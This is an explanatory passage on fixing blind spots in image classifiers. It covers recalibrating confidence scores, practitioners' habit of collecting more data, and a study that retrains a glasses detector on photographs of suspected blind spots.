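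Recalibration keeps the model in use but changes its confidence scores. To help with a blind spot, it has to correct the scores in that region specifically. If a fresh sample shows that "cat" is right for only 20% of the photographs in a region, the score there can drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The model still mislabels the other photographs, but these errors are now known unknowns, and a system that sends uncertain cases to a person will catch them. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues object that calibration methods can neglect rare inputs or sacrifice accuracy for better scores.

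Collecting more data was the most popular response among the practitioners Singla and colleagues interviewed. One of them wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training photographs had green backgrounds and, if so, add more varied ones. Others suggested changes to the model, such as increasing its capacity. According to Yuan and colleagues, requests for new data often involve several teams and take a lot of time, with no guarantee of success.

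Cabrera and colleagues tested whether data from suspected blind spots helps more than other data. They retrained the glasses detector after adding one of three sets of photographs:

- 600 more from the original collection
- 644 ordinary photographs from the web, of people with and without glasses
- 673 photographs from the web that matched the practitioners' most common suspicions, such as clear frames and covered faces.

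The photographs of suspected blind spots gave the best results at almost every training set size. Ordinary web photographs also helped more than extra photographs from the original collection, so part of the benefit came from variety in general. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew, probably because a few hundred photographs make little difference among tens of thousands.
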